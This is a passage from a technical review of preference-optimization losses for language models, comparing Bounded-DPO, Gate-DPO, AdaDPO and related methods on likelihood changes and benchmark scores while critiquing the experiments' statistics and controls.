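With λ = 0.5, Bounded-DPO initially gives the rejected response half the weight of the chosen one. That fraction falls to 9% when the rejected response is a tenth as likely as under the reference model, and to 1% when it is a hundredth as likely. After that, Bounded-DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a gradient weight that still shrinks as the margin grows.

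The mixture also gives a guarantee. If the loss for a pair never rises above its starting value, its modified margin stays at or above zero, so

x1 ≥ λx2 + 1 − λ ≥ 1 − λ.

At λ = 0.5, the chosen response can therefore never become less than half as likely as it was under the reference model. The proof assumes that each training step lowers the loss on the pair containing that response, but a step on a batch of other pairs may not lower it.

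In the small Qwen experiment where DPO lowered the likelihood of chosen responses, Bounded-DPO raised it and lowered the likelihood of rejected responses, as designed. The model also stayed much closer to its reference than under DPO, with or without the added supervised term.

Cho and colleagues then compared scores after training on the full datasets. IFEval tests whether a model follows 541 instructions with checkable requirements, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

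| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in all three comparisons and outperformed DPO at every value of λ tested. However, each result comes from a single run. On IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error of accuracy is around 2 points, about the same as Bounded-DPO's leads over DPO.

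A higher chosen likelihood also didn't guarantee a better score. The supervised term raised it in the small experiment but lowered GSM8K accuracy in the larger one. DPO-Positive, which penalizes any drop in the chosen likelihood below its reference value, raised that likelihood in the small experiment but scored slightly below DPO on IFEval with the 7B model.

The comparison with the supervised term seems to show that Bounded-DPO does more than add supervised training, but the two methods differ in how strong that training is. Cho and colleagues describe β = 0.1 with a supervised coefficient of 1 as a common setting, which makes the supervised gradient on the chosen response at least ten times as large as DPO's own. In Bounded-DPO, the chosen weight exceeds the rejected one by only 0.025 at the start, so a fairer comparison would use a supervised coefficient of about that size.

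### Gate-DPO

*Gradient-Gated DPO* introduces a loss that weakens the rejected push only when the rejected response has become very unlikely. The loss, called Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β [log x1 − g log x2]), with g = σ(50 (s − τ)).

The optimizer treats the gate g as a constant. In the sequence version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities and τ is 0.10. The gate is 0.99 when this mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. In the token version, s is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and τ is 0.005. Its gate can't fall below 0.44, while the sequence version's can fall to 0.007.

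The accompanying analysis uses the parameter gradient, so it doesn't depend on the ratio of probability-space gradients. It gives the earlier equations for unequal weights, with d_l = g · d_w. The gate therefore shrinks the overlap term that can pull the chosen likelihood down. It also weakens the direct decrease in the rejected likelihood, but not the increase that comes from overlap with the chosen response.

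In the earlier two-weight example, a gate between 0.4 and 0.5 raises the chosen likelihood and lowers the rejected one, as intended, but a gate below one third narrows the margin.

The main experiment trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The values are average changes in log-probability, in nats. The last column gives the change for text unrelated to the prompt.

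| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| Sequence gate | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Token gate | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |

With the gates, the chosen likelihood rose slightly instead of falling sharply. The gates also protected the likelihood of unrelated text, but this is only partly desirable because that category includes shuffled words, to which a good model should assign low likelihood.

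IPO is a useful control because it weights the chosen and rejected log-probabilities equally, as DPO does, and ended with the same gap as the sequence gate. Its chosen log-probability fell by only 0.95, so most of the 13-nat difference between DPO and the gate could come from the gate's narrower final gap. The gate's 2.1-nat advantage over IPO at the same gap is a more realistic estimate of what unequal weights contributed.

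With gating, the chosen likelihood rose for all four models on both datasets, including in the settings where DPO lowered it considerably. The size of the effect is less certain. In the paper's tests of different τ values, with the same model and training budget, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by 4.84 instead of 11.90, and the sequence gate raised it by 3.50. *Gradient-Gated DPO* doesn't explain the discrepancy.

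With the token gate, the rejected log-probability in LLaMA-7B rose by 0.08. Shared gradients can explain this rise, but the probability-space gradient can't, because descent in those coordinates always lowers the rejected probability. The paper attributes the rise to a very low gate without measuring the inner product. But with the sequence gate, which can fall much lower, the rejected log-probability still fell by 0.41. Other pairs in the training data could also have caused a change as small as 0.08.

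Evidence that the gates improve the model's answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, picked whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer. They picked the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of cases, depending on the comparison, but the test used only 30 prompts, and many answers from both kinds of model contained repetition loops. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the test, because two runs over 30 prompts give 60 decisions, and no whole number of wins out of 60 equals 52.0% or 68.7%.

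### Supervised training, learning rate and β

Weakening the gradient on the rejected response is nearly equivalent to strengthening the gradient on the chosen one. Chosen and rejected weights of 1 and 0.5 give an update in the same direction as weights of 2 and 1, with a smaller step. Bounded-DPO and Gate-DPO therefore also increase the amount of supervised training relative to the remaining DPO part. An experiment that changes only the ratio of the two weights cannot separate the effect of a weaker rejected gradient from that of more supervised training.

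An experiment could still test whether adapting the weights to each pair matters. One run would use AdaDPO's factor, and another would apply the average of that factor to every pair, which is Flex-DPO with a suitable ratio. If only the adaptive run improved, the benefit would have to come from adapting the factor to each pair. If both improved equally, a fixed ratio favoring the chosen response would be enough. Chen and colleagues compare AdaDPO only with ordinary DPO, in which the factor is always 1.

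*Gradient-Gated DPO* comes close to such a comparison because it includes DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected log-ratio with one coefficient for all pairs. The chosen log-probability still fell by 10.60 with DPO-Shift, whereas it rose with the gates. This would be good evidence for adapting the coefficient to each pair if DPO-Shift's coefficient were close to the average gate value, which was roughly 0.6 to 0.7 during training. With a coefficient closer to 1, DPO-Shift should behave much like DPO, whether or not adapting to each pair helps.

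The learning rate is less of a problem for the likelihood results than for the benchmark scores. Gate-DPO's smaller margin keeps its gradient weight higher for longer. On Pythia-410M, the average weight fell by 25% with the sequence gate and by 44% under DPO over the same stretch of training. But a factor that scales both responses' gradients equally can't change whether a small gradient step raises or lowers the chosen likelihood. The reversals under Gate-DPO and Bounded-DPO are therefore hard to explain by step size alone, and they support the view that the rejected half of the update lowers the chosen likelihood through shared parameters.

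AdaDPO's lead on length-corrected AlpacaEval is the score improvement least likely to come from a change in learning rate or β, because of its grid search, but the lead is small and does not appear on Arena-Hard. The asymmetric naive loss produced a much larger gain without changing β, but only on one dataset and without a search over learning rates. A small amount of supervised training could explain both results. The symmetric version is harder to reconcile with the balance theory, because it moved the weights toward balance on every pair but lost the entire gain.
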